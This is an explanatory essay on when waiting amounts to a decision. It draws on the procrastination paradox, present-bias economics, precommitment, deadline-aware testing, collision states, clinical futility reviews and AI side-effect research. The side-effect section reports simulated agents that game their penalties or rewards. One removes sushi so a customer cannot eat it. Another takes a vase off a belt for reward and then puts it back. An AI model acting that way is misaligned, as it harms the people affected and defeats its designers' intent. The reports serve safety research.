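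A small risk of losing the reward is not enough to justify ending the wait if the reward grows by a constant proportion. Suppose the trust's fund grows by 5 per cent a year after inflation, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that fraud or war will wipe it out. Waiting another year multiplies the expected payout by 1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04, so by this measure the trustees should always wait. But the chance that the fund survives for 500 years is below 1 per cent, and trustees who always wait will eventually lose the money without having spent any. If the annual risk were 5 per cent, the multiplier would be just below 1, and the trustees should spend the money now.

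The problem is also mild if the reward has a ceiling. If pressing after t steps is worth 100 − 100/2^t, there is still no best step, but pressing after seven steps is already worth more than 99, so waiting longer can add less than 1.

### Counting on a later self

The procrastination paradox comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit organisation that studies the safety of advanced AI. It concerns a chain of agents, one for each step in time, which could be successive versions of the same agent. Each wants someone to press a button eventually, and it makes no difference when. An agent has to press only if it cannot prove that a later one will. The first agent reasons as follows:

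1. My successor follows the same rule as I do.
2. So my successor will press the button unless it has proved that a later agent will.
3. I trust my successor's proofs.
4. Either way, my successor or a later agent will press the button.
5. So I do not need to.

If every agent in the chain reasons this way, nobody presses the button. Each agent's confidence depends on the next agent's confidence rather than on an actual press, so the argument resembles a proof by induction without a base case.

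*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reproduces the problem with probabilities instead of proofs. An agent must press if the probability that a later agent will press is below 1, and otherwise may do as it likes. Suppose the probability that someone presses from step 20 onwards were below 1. The probability from step 21 onwards would then also be below 1, so the agent at step 20 would have to press, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies at every step, so all these probabilities must equal 1. But then no agent has to press, and nothing in the model rules out that none ever does, even though every agent is certain that a later one will.

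A finite horizon supplies the missing base case. If there are only ten agents, the tenth has no successor and must press the button. The ninth can correctly predict this, and so can the eighth, so they are justified in trusting their successors. But then nobody presses the button until the last turn. If it had a 10 per cent chance of breaking between turns, it would have only a 39 per cent chance of still working for the tenth agent.

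Discounting might also help, because it makes a very late press worth very little. If each step of delay reduces the value of pressing by 10 per cent, a press after 50 steps is worth about half a per cent of an immediate one. An agent then has to know roughly when someone will press, not just that someone eventually will. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* treats this approach as promising but unproven, and raises the objection that discounting makes a flourishing civilisation that ends after some very long time almost as good as one that lasts for ever, which many people would deny.

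One participant in the same discussion finds the paradox hard to take seriously because infinite chains are so unlikely. The reply is that people see at once that someone has to press the button, so a formal theory that permits endless waiting misses something about good reasoning. In a finite version, the directors of a museum might each leave a fire risk to the next director, who is just as conscientious and will reason in the same way. The museum will not last for ever, but no director expects to be the last, so the base case does not affect any of their decisions.

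People who procrastinate also rely on their later selves, but their mistake is different. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) describes a person who has to miss one of the next four Saturday films to write a report. The films get better each week. Suppose they are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, and that the person has a present bias, counting any future loss at only half its size. On the first Saturday, missing a film worth 3 seems worse than missing one worth 5 next week, which feels like losing 2.5, so the person puts off the report. The same happens on the second and third Saturdays, so the person writes the report on the fourth and misses the best film.

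This person is naive, meaning here that they expect to have no present bias in the future. A sophisticated person has the same bias but predicts it correctly. On the second Saturday, the sophisticated person foresees that delaying would mean missing the film worth 13. That loss feels like 6.5, so they give up the film worth 5 instead.

Without a deadline, the naive person may never act. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) model tasks that require effort now and bring benefits in every later period. Suppose an employee can join a pension plan by spending a tedious day on paperwork, which is as bad for her as losing 100, and will then gain 10 a week. She counts everything in the future at 80 per cent of its value. If she waits a week, the paperwork feels 20 less bad, while the lost week of benefits feels like a loss of only 8. So she plans to do it next week, but then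 she makes the same calculation and puts it off again. After a year, she has lost 520 in benefits by putting off a task that was as bad for her as losing 100.

If she correctly predicted her own behaviour, she would do the paperwork within three weeks. She is willing to wait two weeks, since that feels like losing 16 to save 20, but not three, which feels like losing 24. She therefore acts as soon as she foresees a delay of three weeks or more, and so cannot plan to wait for ever. But a modest error in her prediction is enough to change this. If she thinks that in future she will count later events at 90 per cent instead of 80, she always expects to act within two weeks, which she finds tolerable, so she keeps waiting and never does the paperwork.

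O'Donoghue and Rabin also show that an extra option can make procrastination worse. Suppose the employee's only choice were a simple plan that cost 20 to join and paid 8 a week. Waiting a week would feel like saving 4 and losing 6.4, so she would join at once. Now suppose her employer adds the plan that costs 100 and pays 10 a week, and she can join only one. If she expects to receive the benefits for years, she will choose the better plan, keep intending to join it next week, and never join either plan. Making the goal more important can also make procrastination worse, because people with several options may respond by planning something more ambitious.

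The agents in the procrastination paradox aren't tempted to delay, but they predict that the button will be pressed without a sound reason to think so. The employee makes a definite prediction, that she will do the paperwork next week, and it is false. She could learn this from experience. O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that people sometimes do, but suspect that they learn slowly and don't apply the lesson to the next task.

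### Whole plans, cut-offs and binding

One remedy is to compare complete courses of action instead of deciding one step at a time. If the self-torturer had to choose once among all 1,001 settings, they would not choose the highest, 1,000. An employee who has to choose between joining the pension this week and never joining will join. Vallentyne suggests that judging whole strategies is probably the only way to condemn endless postponement when the reward keeps growing, because always postponing produces nothing.

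This does not single out one strategy for the growing button, where every plan to press is worse than some plan to press later. Arntzenius and colleagues also object to calling a sequence of choices irrational when each choice in it is rational. They argue that an agent only ever faces particular decisions, so a rule about the whole sequence would not motivate it to do anything. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that a sequence can be irrational in this way. Vallentyne raises a related worry that this approach would make the morality of an act depend on the results of following a rule, not directly on the results of the act.

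An agent who instead sets a cut-off in advance may still have reason to pass it when she gets there. Arntzenius and colleagues give the example of an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she does better by taking the next one. She might resolve to stop after a million, but once she has eaten the millionth piece, taking one more would still be better. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she should take it, despite her resolution, if she is sure that this choice will not influence her later ones.

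According to the *Dynamic Choice* entry, the philosopher Michael Bratman holds that a rational planner considers how the whole course of action will look once it is over, and normally avoids changing a plan in ways they will later regret. A self-torturer who abandons a cut-off at setting 10 merely because setting 11 is attractive will have the same reason to abandon the next cut-off, and will regret the setting they end up at.

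David Gauthier and Edward McClennen defend a stronger kind of resoluteness, which has an awkward consequence in a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers someone $1 million for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness. The money arrives in the morning, and the person can keep it whether or not they drink. Gauthier and McClennen hold that someone who did well to form the plan should carry it out and drink. Many people find it hard to see why, since drinking would make the person ill and gain them nothing.

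A cut-off can be useful even if its exact date is arbitrary. An author who promises to stop researching on 1 June could equally well have chosen 3 June. But if the only reason to continue on 1 June is wanting two more days, that reason will be just as strong on 3 June. The author can still move the date in response to new information, such as learning that an archive will open on 2 June, without moving it whenever a little more time seems attractive. Tenenbaum and Raffman add that a fixed date is not always necessary. Someone who takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web has to stop in time to finish the memo, but need not decide in advance exactly when.

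A stronger remedy is for the agent to bind itself, so that its later self cannot change the plan or would be heavily penalized for doing so. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. An employee can have part of each month's pay moved into a retirement fund that penalizes withdrawals, or can promise a friend to save. Arntzenius and colleagues show that binding is useful even to agents who are never tempted or confused. If Eve can commit to stopping at a million pieces, she keeps most of what she wants and stays in the Garden. If she cannot, she may lose everything while reasoning correctly at each step, a loss they attribute to her inability to bind herself rather than to irrationality.

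Being able to bind herself does not settle how many pieces Eve should choose, since a million and one would be better than a million. Her binding must also be very reliable, because there are infinitely many pieces. If she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of slipping at each later piece, independently of the others, she would almost certainly end up taking infinitely many. Over a thousand choices, the chance of any slip would be only about one in ten thousand.

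For people with finite lives, the greater drawback of binding is that they can no longer respond to news. A buyer who has irrevocably promised to buy on Friday must go ahead even if the surveyor finds rot on Thursday. An agent that expects useful information should therefore bind itself only loosely, for example by penalizing delay instead of ruling it out. Binding also requires the agent to see that it needs help. A fully naive employee has no reason to join the savings scheme, because she expects to start saving next month without it.

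## How an agent can tell that waiting has already settled the matter

The employee who puts off joining her pension plan every month could join on any working day, but the way she makes choices will never lead her to do so, so in effect she has already declined. Waiting can also settle a decision because time runs out, and the agent may keep deliberating long afterwards.

An agent has made an effective decision against an option once continued waiting can no longer lead to it. To put this exactly, take the rule by which the agent currently decides when to wait and when to act, and work out the probability that it will choose the option and complete it successfully. The effective decision comes at the first moment when that probability is zero, whether or not anyone notices. This can happen in three ways:

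- The option has lapsed. For example, the seller has sold the house to someone else.
- The option is formally open, but its latest start time has passed. The seller will wait four more weeks, and the buyer's lender needs six.
- The agent could still take the option and complete it, but no evidence that can arrive in time would satisfy the agent's own stopping rule.

A buyer usually hears when someone else has bought the item, and can find out that it is too late to start by listing the remaining steps. It is harder to notice that no evidence could satisfy a rule for when to stop gathering information, because the option is still available and relevant evidence keeps arriving.

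### When no evidence can arrive in time

Suppose a collector wants to buy a painting that may be a forgery, but will do so only if the odds that it is genuine reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent. The odds start even. A laboratory reports on one test a week, and the best possible result doubles the odds. Four such results would raise them to 16 to 1 and a fifth to 32 to 1, so the collector needs at least five weeks. If the seller will withdraw the painting after four, the collector will not buy it whatever the tests show. Deciding on the first day to wait for the tests therefore has the same result as refusing the painting, even if the collector reads every report with an open mind.

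More time makes a purchase possible, but not necessarily likely. Suppose a genuine painting passes each test two-thirds of the time and a forgery one-third of the time, so a pass doubles the odds and a failure halves them. If the seller waits six weeks, the painting must pass the first five tests, because a single failure would limit the odds in week six to 16 to 1, too low to buy. A failure in the first week would therefore rule out a purchase with five weeks still to go.

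| Weeks until the seller withdraws | Chance of buying if the painting is genuine | Overall chance of buying |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 13% | 7% |
| 8 | 28% | 14% |
| 10 | 41% | 21% |
| 20 | 78% | 40% |

An agent waiting for evidence can estimate the chance that evidence will arrive in time and lead it to act. It should make this estimate once using its current beliefs and again assuming the option is good. For the collector, a low first estimate may only mean that the painting is probably a forgery. If the chance is low even for a genuine painting, the tests are too slow for the collector's purpose. With eight weeks, the collector would miss 72 per cent of genuine paintings.

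Whether the collector should lower the standard depends on how it was set. If buying a forgery would lose 19 times as much as buying a genuine painting would gain, the collector breaks even when the odds that the painting is genuine are 19 to 1. With only four weeks, the collector should then refuse at once and save the laboratory fees. If the tests were free, the collector could wait to refuse, since Campbell and colleagues show that an agent that can observe for free never gains by rejecting an option before the deadline.

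But the collector may have chosen 95 per cent out of habit. If a genuine painting would gain 100 and a forgery would lose 100, buying at odds of 16 to 1 is worth about 88, and the collector would lose that by insisting on 19 to 1. An agent that correctly relaxes its standard as time runs out cannot get stuck like this. Frazier and Yu prove that if a deadline is certain to arrive eventually, there is a time by which an agent following the best rule always stops looking, whatever it has seen.

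For some formal tests, statisticians can calculate the chance of acting in time. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) treats evidence as winnings from bets against a hypothesis. The tester starts with 1 and bets on terms that would give no advantage if the hypothesis were true. Rejecting the hypothesis only when the winnings reach 20 keeps the risk of a false rejection at or below 5 per cent. A Bellman equation gives the best expected reward still available, which, with a hard deadline, is the best available chance of reaching 20 in time. Clerico and colleagues prove that the tester can bet as well as possible knowing only the current winnings and the time.

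The same calculation can show that an agent needs a different kind of evidence. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) finds that bolder bets can help a tester who is behind schedule, while cautious bets protect one who is ahead from losses there would be no time to recover. The collector with four weeks is behind schedule from the start. Suppose another laboratory offers a test that 40 per cent of genuine paintings pass and only 2 per cent of forgeries. Although most genuine paintings would fail, a pass would raise the odds from even to 20 to 1. If the painting is genuine, the collector would therefore have a 40 per cent chance of buying it, instead of no chance.

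### States from which there is no way out

Roboticists have a precise account of outcomes that have not happened yet but cannot be prevented. Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* defines an inevitable collision state as one from which a robot will eventually hit an obstacle whatever path it takes. Whether a collision is inevitable depends on how the robot and the obstacles move. LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle two metres from a large wall and travelling towards it at 100 km/h. At low speeds, the region of such states is hardly larger than the obstacles, but it becomes much larger as speed increases.

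If a car heading for a wall has no room to steer round it and can slow by at most 8 metres per second each second, it needs about half a metre to stop from 10 km/h and 48 metres from 100 km/h. A gap of 40 metres is therefore more than enough at 10 km/h, but at 100 km/h the car will hit the wall even if it brakes immediately.

Suppose the driver refuses to brake at more than 2 m/s², to avoid disturbing the passengers. The car then needs 193 metres to stop from 100 km/h. At 150 metres, the car will hit the wall unless the driver breaks this rule and brakes harder. The collector with four weeks is in the same position. At 40 metres, the car will hit the wall however hard the driver brakes.

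Fraichard and Asama apply the idea to a robot that can see only part of its surroundings. They look for motions that guarantee the robot can always avoid whatever appears. An agent that may learn of a deadline at short notice can protect itself similarly by reducing the work that remains. A buyer who has already chosen a lawyer and gathered the papers for a mortgage can meet a seller's ultimatum that an unprepared buyer could not.

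### Losses with no definite end

Many options get worse without closing. For these, an agent can track each option's attainable value, which is the best expected result it could still get from that option. Suppose a farmer cannot decide how to use a field. Each week of delay reduces the value of planting wheat by 5 units and of planting potatoes by 2. A neighbour would rent the field, but will find another one in week six.

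| | Week 0 | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sow wheat | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Plant potatoes | 80 | 72 | 64 |
| Rent to the neighbour | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The farmer can still sow wheat in week eight, so the delay has not been an effective decision against it in the strict sense. But wheat has lost 40 per cent of its value, and the delay has made potatoes the better choice from week seven onwards.

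An agent also has to separate the effects of waiting from the effects of news. Suppose the price of wheat falls by 20 per cent, so wheat sown in week four is worth 64 instead of 80. Wheat sown in week zero would also have sold at the new price, for 80. Of the 36 units lost, 20 are due to the price and 16 to the delay. Good news can hide the loss completely. If the price rises by 25 per cent, wheat sown in week four is worth 100, as it was at the start, but wheat sown in week zero would have been worth 125. The farmer can find the loss from waiting by using today's information to estimate both the present value and the value of having acted at the start.

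The comparison with the start is only a warning, since no choice in week eight can recover the earlier losses.

### What to compare waiting with

AI researchers have met a similar problem while trying to stop agents from causing unwanted side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give an agent a reward for its task and subtract a penalty for moving the world away from a baseline. They measure the change by how much harder it has become to reach other states of the world:

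d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

R(x; s) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can reach state s from x. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so the penalty is larger.

One possible baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, so an agent that does nothing always scores zero change. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a version that compares acting with not acting at each step, and they count the zero penalty for not acting among its merits. It is a merit if the aim is to stop a robot from breaking things. But a nature reserve warden deciding whether to mow a meadow that will otherwise turn into woodland can wait until the meadow has gone and score zero every year, like the charity that watched its lake decline.

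The baseline could instead be the starting state. The warden's score then includes the loss of the meadow and every other change, such as the death of an old oak and a shift in the course of a stream. To keep the score low, the warden might prop up the oak and wall in the stream. Krakovna and colleagues produced this kind of interference in a simulated restaurant, where an agent had to cross the room while a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer. When the penalty measured lost reachability relative to the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer eating it. It left the sushi alone when the baseline was inaction. Turner and colleagues point out that a starting-state baseline can penalise even the movement of a clock's hands.

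Inaction baselines can cause strange behaviour too. In another simulation, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, some versions of the penalty led the agent to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward and put the vase back. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removed the incentive to put it back.

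That remedy can also remove an agent's incentive to undo the effects of its own actions. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, after which the wind may knock over a vase indoors. The agent receives the penalty when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. Such an agent can start something harmful and then wait without further penalty.

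Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when it is dangerous. A driver who does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues add that an agent driving on a winding road would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since doing nothing would have caused a crash that spilled it anyway. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but find it hard to define one that works for every task. Lindner and colleagues say experts can design a safe default for a particular task, though this takes time and is not always feasible. They also suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact courses of events, so that an agent is not penalized for chance changes in the weather.

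For the warden, a reasonable default might be mowing once a year, as wardens of similar meadows do. By that standard, the loss of the meadow counts as a consequence of waiting, but the death of the oak does not. However, someone has to decide what ordinary care includes, and people who disagree about whether to act may also disagree about that.

Attainable value avoids some of this difficulty because it counts only changes that affect what the agent could achieve. The agent may not know what it will want later, but it can track how well it could achieve several possible goals. Turner and colleagues tested this in small simulated rooms and found that as few as five randomly chosen goals were enough to make an agent avoid damage its designers had never specified. Their step-by-step baseline would again show no change from waiting, so to detect those losses an agent would have to compare what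 it can still achieve with what it could have achieved by acting at the start.

### AI agents that receive information late

An agent can also use up its options by working while a question remains open. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly missing information loses its value as an agent works without it. They used 84 versions of tasks from three benchmarks. Each version's instructions left out something, such as the goal, a data source or a rule. Four AI models attempted the tasks from one benchmark, and three of those models attempted the rest.

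There were more than 6,000 runs. In some, the model received the missing information after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the number of actions it usually needed with full instructions. In others, it had full instructions from the start or never received the missing information. The figures below give the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never | From the start |
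|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Inputs, tool-use tasks | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Inputs, code repair | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

In the tool-use tasks, giving the models the goal early worked almost as well as giving it at the start, but giving it after 70 per cent of the usual actions worked no better than never giving it. One task required data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and the models chose the wrong format unless told otherwise. A correction after 10 per cent of the usual actions solved the problem. At 50 per cent, two of the three models had to discard several actions, and at 90 per cent all three had already finished the task in the wrong format.

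Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway through a task, because an agent can partly make up for its absence by exploring. The evidence is weak in the tool-use tasks, where the advantage at the halfway point was 0.36 to 0.33, or about one case in 28. They also state that information supplied after the midpoint is worse than none, but in code repair, learning the goal or the inputs helped even 90 per cent of the way through. In the third benchmark, a simulated company, the tasks were so hard that the timing of information about the goal made no reliable difference.

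They explain the decline with an upper limit on the value of late information:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing information. In the tool-use tasks, knowing the goal from the start raised the success rate by 0.40, so if C were 0.75, learning the goal late could add at most 0.10. This limit assumes that the agent cannot undo those actions. A programmer can often rewrite code, which may be why late information helped more in code repair. The formula is also too strict. If the first action depends on the goal, C is already 1 and the limit is zero, even though most of the task lies ahead. Counting the dependent actions as a share of the whole task would avoid this.

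Gulati and colleagues also looked for a "point of no return", which they define as the latest time at which the information still produced a statistically significant improvement over never receiving it. They found one, at 30 per cent, only for information about goals and rules in tasks that an agent was bound to fail without it. They found no sharp cut-off in the other cases. A point of no return differs from an effective decision because a larger experiment could detect smaller improvements and so put the point later, and some individual runs may have become hopeless long before it.

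In a further 300 sessions on the simulated company tasks, models could choose when to ask. The instructions warned them that something might be missing and told them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Judging by the tool-use results, these questions came far too late to clarify a goal. But asking earlier and more often did not guarantee better results, since GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3 per cent of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11 per cent.

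The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, because some of the averages rest on only five cases and the models date from late 2025. More importantly, the agents kept working until the information arrived. An agent that stopped to wait would have lost time but would not have built anything on a wrong assumption. The experiment therefore measures how much is lost by carrying on without an answer, which can be much more than is lost by pausing.

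### Reviews, expiry dates and their errors

Medical researchers regularly have to decide whether to keep waiting for evidence. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* describes scheduled reviews that assess whether a trial is likely to meet its objectives if it continues. Sometimes the reviewers can see that the trial will never produce enough evidence. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of blood-thinning treatments for COVID-19 in which only five of 558 patients had any of the serious events that the researchers were counting. The investigators stopped the trial because the final number of events would have been too small to support a reliable conclusion.

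In less obvious cases, reviewers can calculate conditional power, the chance that the final result will be statistically significant given the results so far. This figure depends heavily on what they assume about the patients still to come. In one example from Ortega‐Villa and colleagues, a trial with disappointing results at the halfway point has a conditional power of 36 per cent if the treatment works as well as the researchers originally expected, but 1 per cent if the current trend continues.

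Relying on the current trend can lead to false alarms. In 2011, reviewers of the lung cancer trial LUME-Lung 2 calculated a conditional power of about 10 per cent from the trend, below the trial's limit of 20 per cent, and recommended that it stop recruiting. Under the original assumption, they would have calculated 62 per cent. When the researchers analysed the data the following year, the treatment had a statistically significant benefit.

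Frequent reviews make it more likely that a trial of an effective treatment will be stopped early. Suppose a trial has a 10 per cent chance of missing a treatment that works as well as expected. If reviewers check six times and stop whenever conditional power (the chance of a positive final result, given the data so far) falls below 20 per cent assuming the current trend continues, the chance of missing the treatment rises to about 31 per cent. If they calculate conditional power using the originally expected effect instead, that chance cannot exceed 12.5 per cent however often they check. But if the original expectation was too hopeful, they may continue a trial that has little chance of success.

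Another method, reverse conditional power, needs no assumption about how well the treatment works. Reviewers calculate how often a trial that only just succeeded would have had results this poor at the same stage, and stop if the figure is 2.5 per cent or less. With six reviews, this raises the chance of missing an effective treatment only from 10 to about 11 per cent. Other agents can ask a similar question before abandoning an inquiry. The collector, for example, might ask how often a genuine painting would have done this badly in its first few tests.

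An agent can also record the latest date it could start on each option as that option's expiry date. If a seller will wait until 30 June and the purchase takes six weeks, the buyer has to start by 19 May. If the buyer wants a ten-day survey first, they have to order it by 9 May. These dates are easy to calculate, and without them an agent can easily miss that an option has already expired. But they are only as reliable as the information used to calculate them. A seller may invent a deadline to hurry the buyer, so the buyer should ask what the deadline depends on.

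When the deadline is unknown, the agent can use the lapse rate to set a provisional review date. If the option has a 10 per cent chance of lapsing each week, the chance that it has gone reaches 20 per cent after a little over two weeks, so a review then might be sensible. Waiting for notice that the option has lapsed is no substitute, because Campbell and colleagues show that such a notice does not improve the choice of when to claim an uncertain reward. By the time it arrives, there is no reward to claim. The notice is still useful if it lets the agent stop paying for research and turn to something else.

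It also helps to write down at the start what will happen if the agent never acts. The warden might write that the meadow will be woodland within ten years. The forecast may be wrong, and people may disagree about it, but it takes little effort to make, and later reviewers can check the meadow against it. If the meadow is disappearing faster than forecast, they know they have less time than the warden thought.

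None of these dates will catch a gradual loss, so the farmer could instead agree to review the decision once the best attainable value has fallen by 10 per cent, which would happen in week two. The figure is as arbitrary as any other cut-off set in advance, and it works only if the farmer keeps comparing with the original value. If a business loses 4 per cent of its value each month while its owner considers selling, an owner who compares each month only with the one before will never see a 10 per cent fall, even though the business will have lost 39 per cent of its value after a year. Comparing with the original price would show that the loss had passed 10 per cent in the third month.
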